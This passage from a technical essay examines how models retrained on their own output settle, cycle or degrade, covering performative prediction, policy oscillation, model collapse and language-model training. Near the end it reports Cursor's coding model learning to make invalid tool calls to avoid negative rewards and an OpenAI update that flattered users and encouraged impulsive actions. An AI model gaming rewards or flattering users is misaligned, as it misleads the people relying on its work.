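If engineers know the weights, they can reverse the distortion by dividing the predicted odds of failure by $w$, which turns the 63.5% in the table back into 94%. Wang makes the same kind of correction to a logistic regression trained on only a fraction $\pi_0$ of the common class, by adding $\log \pi_0$ to the intercept.

The evidence for tree models is mixed. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* reports that such a formula generally improved predictions from both logistic regression and tree-based models. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that it can leave the probabilities poorly calibrated, partly because decision trees can be biased toward the *rare* class. According to Liu, the formula also fails after SMOTE because artificial records change more than the class balance.

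The alternative is to learn the correction from held-out data. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the outcomes, and *isotonic regression* fits a rising step function. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Both errors are lower than the untreated model's 0.052, but Liu did not recalibrate the untreated model, and doing so might have worked just as well.

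The choice of recalibration method matters for a policy like SquareCB because the policy uses the gaps between the predictions for different actions. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which corrected the average prediction but did not make overly extreme predictions any less extreme, so the gaps would still be too wide. Isotonic regression can make the gaps too narrow, because two predictions that fall on the same step become exactly equal. If it merged the 94% and 93% predictions in the example, SquareCB would try the second action on 25% of such payments instead of 7.1%.

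Recalibration on a bandit log can also look successful when it isn't. In the 900/100 log, suppose a model is right about the strong action but predicts 80% for the weak one instead of 70%. Its calibration error is only 0.01 because 90% of the records come from the strong action, yet the predicted gap between the two actions is half the true one. Checking each action separately would reveal the mistake, but the log has too few records of the weak action to do this reliably.

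### Is supervised learning on bandit logs fundamentally flawed?

Vangara and Egg argue that empirical risk minimization (ERM) assumes complete data, so a log dominated by successful actions distorts the estimated success rate for each case and action. They conclude that their result "highlights a fundamental flaw in using ERM for bandit feedback".

This is too strong as a general claim. Having few attempts at an action in the log makes the estimate for that action less precise, but doesn't bias it if the model is well specified and the log records everything that influenced the choice. SquareCB and FALCON are also counterexamples. Both algorithms train supervised models on data from their own policies, and their average regret still provably approaches zero under their assumptions.

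It is safer to say only that plain ERM can fail if the model is misspecified, if unrecorded factors influenced the choice, or if some combinations are missing from the log, and that it is unreliable where the log has few records. Adyen's imperfect model and fixed training window are both consistent with this claim, though we can't tell from the experiment whether either caused the 0.2% loss.

The remedy depends on which claim is right. Adyen could reweight its existing logs at almost no cost if imbalance were the problem, but if coverage is the problem, it needs to try weak actions more often, and more payments will fail. In the example with 1,000 exploratory payments, moving from the 900/100 split to an even one results in 80 fewer successful payments.

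## When repeated retraining settles, diverges or cycles

The Adyen experiment covered a single retraining, so it can't show what would happen after ten or fifty. The main theory of the long run is *performative prediction*, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are later judged on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters $\theta$ and write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear after a company deploys it. The company then retrains on those data alone:

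$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

This procedure is *repeated risk minimization*. It corresponds to a training window exactly one generation long, with unlimited data in it.

A stable point $\theta_S$ is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, so it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself. An *optimal point* $\theta_O$ has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data:

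$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Without feedback, 70% of one kind of case and 30% of another succeed. With feedback, each percentage point that a prediction moves away from 50% moves the true rate 0.2 points in the same direction. For the first kind, the stable model predicts 75%, and 75% succeed. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% succeed. The optimal model still has a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push the success rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

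Retraining won't reach that optimal model, because a prediction of 77% fits the data that model produces better than 83% does. A stable point can also be far worse than the optimum. The lender in the earlier example, who retrained only on accepted applicants, ended at a stable point where they rejected 90% of the people who would have repaid.

### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

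$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{smoothness}}{\text{convexity}} < 1$$

*Sensitivity* is the farthest the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two datasets is how far, on average, you would have to move the records to turn one into the other. *Smoothness* is the most the slope of the loss can change when a record or the parameters change by one unit, so a higher value means a less smooth loss. *Convexity* is the smallest amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.

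Suppose two companies start with models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity times $d$. Multiplying this by the smoothness gives the largest possible difference in slope between their two loss functions, and dividing by the convexity gives the largest possible distance between the two minima, which are the next models. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most the ratio above. Reducing the distance from the stable point to 1% of its starting value takes at most seven retrainings if the ratio is 0.5, but can take 44 if it is 0.9.

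The condition also limits how far the stable point can be from the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance is at most twice the sensitivity times the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, divided by the convexity, so the stable model is nearly optimal when sensitivity is low.

Without all three properties, retraining can alternate forever. Suppose a model always predicts the same number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if that number is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining with squared loss makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and it is completely wrong every time. A model that always predicted one half would have a quarter of the error. The sensitivity is infinite because a tiny change near one half can reverse every outcome. The alternating hospital alarm had the same kind of threshold.

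Low sensitivity does not guarantee that retraining will settle if the loss has no curvature. With a linear loss, the minimum is always at one end of the allowed range, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining makes the model jump between the two ends, however weak the feedback is.

Loops that meet the condition converge, but some that violate it also converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features a little (low sensitivity) and failed to converge when they changed them a lot (high sensitivity). Only the lowest sensitivity tested, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. In a version with two features, the model visibly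 oscillated at high sensitivity.

The guarantee is weaker for finite samples. It requires the ratio to be below one half, and the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the guarantee useless for a model with 56 features like Adyen's. Retraining may still work well with far fewer records than the proof requires.

### Hardt's recursion

The theorem bounds the size of the feedback but ignores its direction. Hardt studies a simpler case in which both can be calculated. Suppose that after a company deploys model $f_t$, the average outcome for a case $x$ is

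$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

The *stable signal* $\alpha f^*(x)$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The number $\beta$ is how much the outcome changes for each unit of the prediction. If $\beta$ is positive, predictions partly fulfil themselves, as on the video platform described earlier. If $\beta$ is negative, they partly defeat themselves, as when drivers crowd onto the route an app predicts will be fastest.

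The company retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction. For each case, it therefore chooses the number $a$ that minimizes $(a-m)^2+\delta a^2$, where $m$ is the average outcome. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = m/(1+\delta)$, so the next model is

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. The model converges if $|\beta|$ is less than $1+\delta$. Here are four runs for a single case with a stable signal of 1 and a starting prediction of 0:

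| Generation | $\beta$ = 0.5, $\delta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = −0.8, $\delta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = −1.2, $\delta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = −1.2, $\delta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.33 | −0.49 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.74 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 0.41 | −0.90 | 0.27 |
| Stable point | 2.00 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

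With $\beta = 0.5$, the prediction approaches its stable point smoothly. With $\beta = -0.8$, it alternates above and below the stable point, but the swings shrink by a fifth with each retraining. With $\beta = -1.2$, they grow by a fifth each time. Adding a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ in the last case changes the multiplier from −1.2 to −0.8, and the prediction converges.

The penalty is ordinary *regularization*, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it weakens the feedback, but it also moves the stable point from 0.45 to 0.37. Perdomo and colleagues also note that a quadratic penalty can make a loop converge by adding convexity.

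In this recursion, only negative feedback makes the predictions alternate. Strong positive feedback makes them grow without limit. With $\beta = 1.2$ and no penalty, they would be 1, 2.2, 3.64 and so on.

Random errors can keep a theoretically stable loop from settling. If each retraining adds an independent error, the model with $\beta = -0.8$ keeps varying around its stable point, with a standard deviation 1.67 times that of a single error. Successive generations tend to fall on opposite sides of that point.

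The hospital example settles if doctors respond in proportion to the predicted risk. Suppose again that 40% of certain patients die without extra treatment, and that a predicted risk of 40% leads to enough treatment to halve that rate. If the number of deaths prevented is proportional to the predicted risk, $\beta = -0.5$. The first model predicts 40%, and 20% die. The second predicts 20%, and 30% die. The third predicts 30%, and 25% die. The loop eventually settles at 26.7%. With the cutoff alarm, it alternated forever, even though treatment was just as effective.

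At this stable point the predictions are exactly right, but 67 more patients per 1,000 die than under the first model, which predicted twice as many deaths as occurred. A hospital that judged its models only by accuracy would prefer the stable one.

### Skipping ahead and changing the ranking

Hardt shows that a company can calculate the stable point after two retrainings. In the run with $\beta = -1.2$ and no penalty, the first three predictions are 0, 1 and −0.2. Dividing the second change by the first gives −1.2/1, which is $\beta$. The signal is then 1, and the stable point is $1/(1+1.2)$, or about 0.45. The calculation works even though ordinary retraining would never reach that point. But it requires precise predictions and fails if the signal or the feedback changes between generations.

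If $\beta$ is the same for every case, the stable predictions are all proportional to the stable signal, so they rank the cases correctly. In Hardt's example, display position determines 90% of clicks and item quality 10%, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. But with $\beta = 0.9$, removing 99% of the initial error takes 44 retrainings, or about ten months if the company retrains weekly.

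The ranking can be wrong if the feedback varies between videos. Suppose video A has a signal of 1.0 and $\beta = 0.2$, while video B has a signal of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.5$. Their stable predictions are $1.0/0.8 = 1.25$ and $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, so B ranks higher even though it is the worse video. A penalty of $\delta = 2$ would restore the right order, with predictions of 0.36 for A and 0.32 for B, because a large penalty reduces the effect of the feedback.

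If only the ranking matters, a company can rescale the model to a fixed overall size after each retraining instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the rescaled model approaches the direction of the stable signal even under arbitrarily strong positive feedback, as long as it doesn't start in exactly the opposite direction. The proof doesn't cover negative feedback. With a signal of 1 and $\beta = -1.2$, retraining turns a model that ranks everything correctly into one that is $1-1.2=-0.2$ times the signal. Rescaling restores the model's size but leaves its ranking reversed. The next retraining makes the ranking correct again, and the two rankings alternate forever.

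### What the recursion assumes

Hardt's basic result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit each case separately, and outcomes that respond in proportion to the latest prediction. If the response is instead proportional in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, the same recursion applies to success probabilities.

Another assumption, *shared support*, is that no kind of case disappears from the data. A lender with selective labels violates this assumption, because retraining adds no new outcomes for the applicants it rejects.

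The environment may also change over time. If the feedback stays weak enough, the effect of the first model still disappears, but later models follow the changes in the environment instead of settling. If those changes follow a regular seasonal pattern, the models end up in a regular cycle too. On a chart, this could look like oscillation caused by the feedback loop, but the cycle would stop if the seasonal changes stopped.

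In a bandit like Adyen's, the reward model predicts each action's chance of success. These predictions affect which action Adyen chooses, but not how a given action turns out on a given payment, because the bank doesn't see them. So $\beta$ in the recursion is zero, and with unlimited data and full support a single retraining would reach the stable point. If Adyen's performance does oscillate, the cause must be something that Hardt's basic result excludes, such as too little data, missing combinations or a model that can't fit every case.

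### Cycles from switching between best actions

When a policy always takes the action with the highest prediction and two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the model can move all the traffic from one to the other. SquareCB's probabilities change continuously with the predictions, but they can shift almost as abruptly. With four actions and $\gamma$ = 10,000, an action tied for best gets 25% of the traffic, and one whose prediction is 0.1 percentage points lower gets 7%.

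Researchers have studied the resulting cycles mainly in *policy iteration*, the planning method behind the earlier example with four positions in a row. It estimates the long-run value of each position under the current policy, then switches to the policy that looks best by those estimates. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explains the cycles by dividing the space of possible parameters into regions within which every model recommends the same policy. Fitting a model to a policy's data gives a point in this space, and the region it falls in determines the next policy.

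If a policy's point lies in its own region, the process stops there. Otherwise it moves to another policy. With a finite number of policies and no noise, it must eventually return to one it has used before, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. There may be several cycles, and the starting policy determines which one the process reaches.

The argument also applies to a bandit trained only on its latest generation. The earlier FALCON+ example, in which a linear model alternated between a perfect policy and a poor one, is a cycle of length two.

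Bertsekas (2011) gives an example with two positions, restated here with rewards instead of costs. At position 1, a policy can try to stay, which earns a reward of 1 and nearly always works, or move to position 2, which earns nothing. From position 2 it always returns to position 1, again earning nothing. A reward received one step later counts 90% as much. The model used to estimate the value of each position is very crude and always values position 2 at exactly twice position 1.

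- Under the policy that moves, nobody earns anything, so the model values both positions at 0. Staying then looks better, because it earns 1 immediately.
- Under the policy that stays, position 1 is worth about 10, so the model values position 2 at 20. Moving now appears to be worth $0.9\times20 = 18$ and staying only $1+0.9\times10 = 10$, so the policy switches back.

The process therefore alternates between the best policy and the worst one. If it updates the model in small steps instead, the estimated value of position 1 settles near 1.11, which isn't correct for either policy. The two actions look equally good at that value, and the policy can still keep switching. Bertsekas calls this *chattering*. An engineer who looked only at the model's parameters would think that learning had converged.

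Cycling also weakens the theoretical guarantee on performance. Suppose the estimated values are never off by more than $e$ and, as in this example, each step of delay reduces a reward to 90% of its value. If the process settles on one policy, that policy falls short of the best one by at most $18e$. If the policies keep cycling, the limit is $180e$. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that we often can't check how far the policies in a cycle are from the best one.

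Tetris is the best-known possible case of cycling outside toy examples. Policy iteration with a standard set of 22 features scored a few thousand points on average, while a random search over the weights of the same features scored 600,000 to 900,000. In 2010 Bertsekas took this as a sign that policy iteration was cycling between poor policies, but in 2011 he called the cause an open question. Two quite different methods also scored only a few thousand with those features, so oscillation may not be the main explanation.

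### When each policy makes the other look better

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an even simpler example. A policy makes one choice, left or right. The left path leads through positions B and D and earns 0 in total. The right path leads through C and E and earns 2. The model represents B and E identically, and does the same for C and D, so it must give both positions in each pair the same value.

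The true remaining reward is 0 at B, 1 at D, 2 at C and 3 at E. Suppose the policy goes left. It visits B and D, and the model correctly learns the values 0 and 1, but it also gives D's value to C, so going right appears to be worth 1 and going left 0. The policy switches to the right. It visits C and E, and the model correctly learns the values 2 and 3. This time it gives E's value to B, so going left appears to be worth 3 and going right 2. The policy switches back, and total reward alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

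Both models fit their own training data perfectly. An engineer who checked the prediction error on each generation's logs would find none.

Exploration doesn't help much here. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the data comes from the right path. The model then values B and E at $3\rho$ and C and D at $1+\rho$, so left looks better whenever $\rho$ is above one half. If the policy goes right 97.5% of the time, the estimates are 2.93 for left and 1.98 for right. The exploratory trips show that B is worth nothing, but the model averages this with the much more common data from E. More flexible features would solve the problem, because the model could then value B and E separately.

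Young and Sutton made two more versions by changing only the order of the rewards on each path. The right path is always better by 2, but the outcomes are completely different:

| Version | Estimates after going left (left / right) | Estimates after going right (left / right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 | Alternates forever |
| Two stable points | 0 / −1 | −1 / 2 | Keeps going the way it started |
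| Worst case | 0 / −1 | 3 / 2 | Always ends up going left |

The last row is arguably worse than an oscillation. Performance is steady, retraining changes nothing, and the policy is the worst one available.

According to Bertsekas's 2011 analysis, the process can't cycle in examples like these if the weights used in the fit stay fixed as the policy changes. But fixed weights don't guarantee a good policy. In the oscillating version, the policy settles on right when the right path gets 40% of the weight, and on left when the right path gets 60%.

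Young and Sutton also tested common learning algorithms, which update the model a little at a time. Q-learning, which explored on 5% of its decisions, oscillated as predicted. Two algorithms that gradually adjust their action probabilities settled on a mixture of left and right. A neural network with two hidden units also struggled, while one with four eventually did well on all three versions. This suggests that the trouble arises when a model is too simple for its task, which Adyen's boosted trees mostly aren't. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (Wagner, 2011) treats many methods that switch abruptly as an extreme case of gradual ones, which suggests a range of behaviour between the two.

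*Policy churn*, which is easy to confuse with oscillation, means that the preferred action changes on many cases from one model to the next, often because two actions were nearly tied. Suppose the success rates of two actions differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on 20% of payments, and retraining changes the choice on half of them. The policy then changes on 10% of all payments, but the overall success rate moves by at most 0.01 points. Churn doesn't have to affect performance or bring back an earlier policy. In a two-generation cycle, by contrast, each policy resembles the policy two generations back more than the one just before it.

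### A toy model of forgetting

None of these examples quite captures the Goldfish hypothesis, in which a good policy leaves too few failures for the next model to learn from. The simplest way to express that idea is an equation invented here for illustration:

$$q_{t+1} = a - b\,\bar q_t$$

Here $q_{t+1}$ is the quality of the next generation, and $\bar q_t$ is the average quality of the last $k$ generations, which supply equal shares of the training window. Each extra point of average quality in the window lowers the next generation's quality by $b$ points. The steady level is $a/(1+b)$.

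For positive $b$, quality settles only if $b$ is less than $k$. A disturbance in one generation is diluted among $k$ generations of data, so its effect on the next generation is only $b/k$ times as large. If $b$ equals $k$, the swings stay the same size and repeat every $k+1$ generations.

Take $b = 1.5$ and $a = 25$, which gives a steady level of 10, and suppose one generation happens to reach 11 after a long period at 10:

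| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of one generation ($k$ = 1) | 11 | 8.50 | 12.25 | 6.63 | 15.06 | 2.41 | 21.39 |
| Window of two generations ($k$ = 2) | 11 | 9.25 | 9.81 | 10.70 | 9.61 | 9.76 | 10.47 |

With a window of one generation, each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last. With a window of two generations, the swings fade, and a full cycle takes about three generations instead of two. An engineer looking only for alternating good and bad weeks could miss this slower pattern.

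Nobody has fitted this equation to a deployed system. Taken at face value, the Adyen results would give $b = 2$, because the second-generation loss was twice SquareCB's original gain. Adyen's 30-day window holds about four weekly generations, so the swings would fade even at this value. But one comparison can't establish $b$, especially when the exploration method changed between generations.

The equation also leaves out much that matters, including the upper limit on real quality and the fact that two policies with the same success rate can produce very different data. A loss of coverage could seriously damage the next model without changing average quality.

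### When people respond late

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the latest model. In practice, loan applicants may take years to work out what a lender's new model rewards, and some learn faster than others. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

This memory can make a loop unstable. In one of their examples, the data are a single number $d$, and retraining sets the next model equal to $d$. If deploying a model $\theta$ changes the data to $1+0.6\,\theta$, retraining converges to 2.5. If the previous data also carry over, so that the new value is $1+0.6\,d+0.6\,\theta$, each retraining multiplies the change in the model by 1.2, and the model grows without limit. With memory, retraining in this example converges only if the sensitivity, the coefficient 0.6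 in both terms, is below one half instead of below one.

A slow response can also stabilize retraining. In another of Brown and colleagues' models, a fixed share of the data changes in response to the latest model in each round, while the rest stays as it was. With a share of one half, the multiplier in Hardt's unstable loop with $\beta = -1.2$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5\times(-1.2) = -0.1$. Starting from 0, the predictions are then 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, which is very close to the stable point.

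Brown and colleagues also consider $k$ groups of equal size. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. With feedback of strength $\beta$, this gives the same equation as the toy model of forgetting, with $b = -\beta$. Two groups are therefore enough to make the predictions settle when $\beta = -1.2$.

A company could instead wait until everybody has responded before it retrains. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges under suitable conditions. For the $k$ groups, waiting takes a similar number of rounds but fewer retrainings. But when $\beta = -1.2$, which is outside the range of their guarantee, the swings grow again, because waiting removes the damping that the slower group provided and exposes each retraining to the full feedback.

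### The limits of plain retraining

Repeated risk minimization always deploys the model that looks best on the latest data, so, as Brown and colleagues point out, it never explores. It can find a stable point, but finding the optimum may require deploying models that look worse. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a company can verify a stable point by retraining once, but can verify an optimum only by comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce.

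Slow feedback is another limit. Traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but a lender may wait years to see who defaults. At that pace, a loop that needs 44 retrainings would take decades to settle, and the economy would change long before then. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when data must come from real deployments, and suggest that methods that retrain many times may be practical only in simulation.

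They also know of no study that has recorded how real data change across a range of deployed models. Such a record would cover only the models that were deployed, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments therefore use invented data, or real data with an invented response to the model. Without measurements of the real response, a company can't tell whether its system meets the conditions for convergence.

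## Language models and agents trained on their own output

A chatbot retrained on its own conversations is also a deployed policy. The case is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward comes from users, automatic tests or another model. The feedback is partial, as at Adyen, because a user rates only the reply they received. Cursor says the training method for its code-completion model, Tab, works only on suggestions from the model's current version, so after each update it has to deploy the new version to collect more data.

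Exploration and logging are easier for text. A language model writes by drawing one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so its replies vary without added randomness, and the operator can calculate the propensity of each one. Rewards are harder to get right because a thumbs-up or another model's score is only a proxy for a good answer, whereas a bank's approval is exactly what Adyen wants.

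Language models also learn by imitation, without a reward. Adyen's reward model learns from a declined payment in the log that the action was a poor choice. But when engineers train a language model to imitate earlier output, they also train it to copy every mistake in that output.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained later generations of models on text from earlier ones. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they found damage in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. The language-model tests were small, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) calls them simplistic.

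*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare content disappears first because models seldom produce it. If a phrase appears in one of 10,000 training documents, and a model that has learned every frequency exactly writes 10,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents can't produce it. After ten generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is 84%. A phrase that starts in ten documents has an 18% chance of disappearing over the same ten generations.

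Common content lasts far longer. If each generation fits a bell curve to $n$ samples from the one before, then after $T$ generations the variance is typically about $e^{-T/n}$ times its original value, so serious narrowing takes about $n$ generations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the damage, but the bound grows much faster, with $T^2$, and can't be right for large samples. For a million samples and 10,000 generations, it implies a distance of at least 0.22 between the first and last curves, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a direct calculation gives about 0.05.

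Critics of the original experiments replied that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that the error stays bounded if the real data remain in the growing pool. The phrase example shows why. The original document stays in the pool, so the phrase never disappears completely. Its share of the pool still changes at random, but each new batch is a smaller part of the total and changes it less. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, the variance from all later rounds together is at most

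$$\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\cdots \approx 0.645$$

times what a single generation of full replacement would add.

Adding fresh real data protects the phrase less in this example. If a tenth of each new training set is real and the latest model generates the rest, the phrase can always return, but in the long run about two-thirds of generations would lack it.

Two claims about collapse can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement, while *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data improves the outcome. Suppose 0.1% of a training set comes from a flawed model that puts some frequency at 60% instead of 50%. However large the dataset grows, the estimate stays at 50.01%, so more data no longer helps, but the remaining error is only 0.01 percentage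 points.

Definitions of model collapse also differ. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as any decline in performance as generations of models train on more and more synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) requires the error to be significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data* tested large-scale training on synthetic data for a single generation. The range of word sequences shrank, but the benefits could outweigh this loss when the right kind of synthetic data was mixed with natural text in the right proportion. Textbook-style synthetic data did show patterns like those of collapse. Because the test covered only one generation, it can't show whether the losses would build up over repeated training.

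### What happens with unlimited data

Hardt applies the recursion from the previous section to language models. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities of each next token in real text and $P_t$ the probabilities given by generation $t$. If a share $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, then

$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

If the operator instead keeps all past data and adds $r$ units of real text and $g$ units of generated text each round, the error shrinks in proportion to

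$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

The exponent is the fresh share of each round's additions. The table gives the number of retrainings needed, for a starting pool as large as one round's additions:

| Fresh share | Halve the error, latest output only | Halve the error, all data kept | Cut it by 90%, latest output only | Cut it by 90%, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 4 | about 130 |
| 20% | 4 | 45 | 11 | about 140,000 |
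| 10% | 7 | about 1,500 | 22 | about 15 billion |

The error falls so slowly when all the data is kept because the pool still contains the early models' mistakes. When only the latest model's output is used, the share of fresh data can fall as $1/t$ and the error still disappears eventually, but if the share falls as $1/t^2$, some error remains forever.

Under the first formula, a model trained with no fresh text never changes. This appears to conflict with the collapse experiments because Hardt assumes unlimited data in which every relevant context remains represented. In the phrase example, the average frequency over many runs also stays at one in 10,000, but the phrase disappears in most runs and becomes much more common in a few. An operator therefore has reason to keep the first dataset if it was good, and to remove the output of early models if they were wrong.

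Sampling errors also pass from one generation to the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits each new model's error into the current round's sampling error and an effect inherited from earlier rounds. In one test, a router chose among language models and so determined which responses it later learned from. Standard confidence regions, which ignore the inherited effect, contained the stable point less often than they should.

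### When every attempt succeeds

The closest parallel to Adyen's disappearing failures comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. The method then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

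Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the prompt gives no learning signal.

A prompt that the model solves half the time gives a signal in 99% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 90% this falls to 57%, and at 99% to 8%. A single failure among eight attempts has a large effect because it gets $A = -2.65$, while each of the seven successes gets only 0.38.

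A shortage of failures should therefore stall GRPO training, but at Adyen it may have made the next model worse. GRPO adjusts an existing model, so a prompt that gives no training signal doesn't change it. Adyen fits a model to recent data, so it can lose information from older failures. If a GRPO-trained model gets worse at a prompt, perhaps because of training on other prompts, it starts failing again, which restores the signal.

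Developers can waste fewer attempts by choosing prompts with mixed results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains chatbots on prompts whose responses get low or widely varying scores from a reward model. The researchers found that picking only the prompts with the lowest average scores was unreliable, because the scores often reflected style, such as length, instead of difficulty. Cursor selects and creates harder tasks while training its coding model Composer 2.5. However, developers who permanently drop all mastered prompts might not notice if the model later forgets how to solve them.

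Discarding failed examples can do more harm than running out of them. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never brought a negative reward. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

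A subtler flaw in the reward encouraged Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This incentive never reversed, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

### User ratings and a spreading habit

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,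 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so they partly shared the new reward's weakness. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This was one bad generation with several changes at once, so it isn't evidence of a cycle, and the effect of the ratings can't be isolated.

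OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures that lasted for several model generations. The company first clearly noticed it after launching GPT-5.1, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. One source was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

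ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. During training, mentions also became more common in responses generated without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then found many examples containing "goblin" and similar words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers became training examples for later models.

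OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. Mentions therefore drifted upward, with an interruption caused by a change from outside the loop. OpenAI doesn't report a test that removed only the recycled examples, so we can't tell how much of the drift those examples caused.

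### A customer-service model that learns from its failures

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system designed to avoid such problems. It handles customer service for the food-delivery company Keeta in seven regions. Its model, with 31 billion parameters, first learned from conversations handled by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then shared the live traffic with it. Each later generation starts from the previous one and learns from its failures:

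1. An outside AI model looks for failures in live conversations without seeing earlier quality labels or which version wrote the replies. A separate review must confirm each failure.
2. The outside model separates the customer-service model's own mistakes from faulty instructions, tools or software, which engineers repair.
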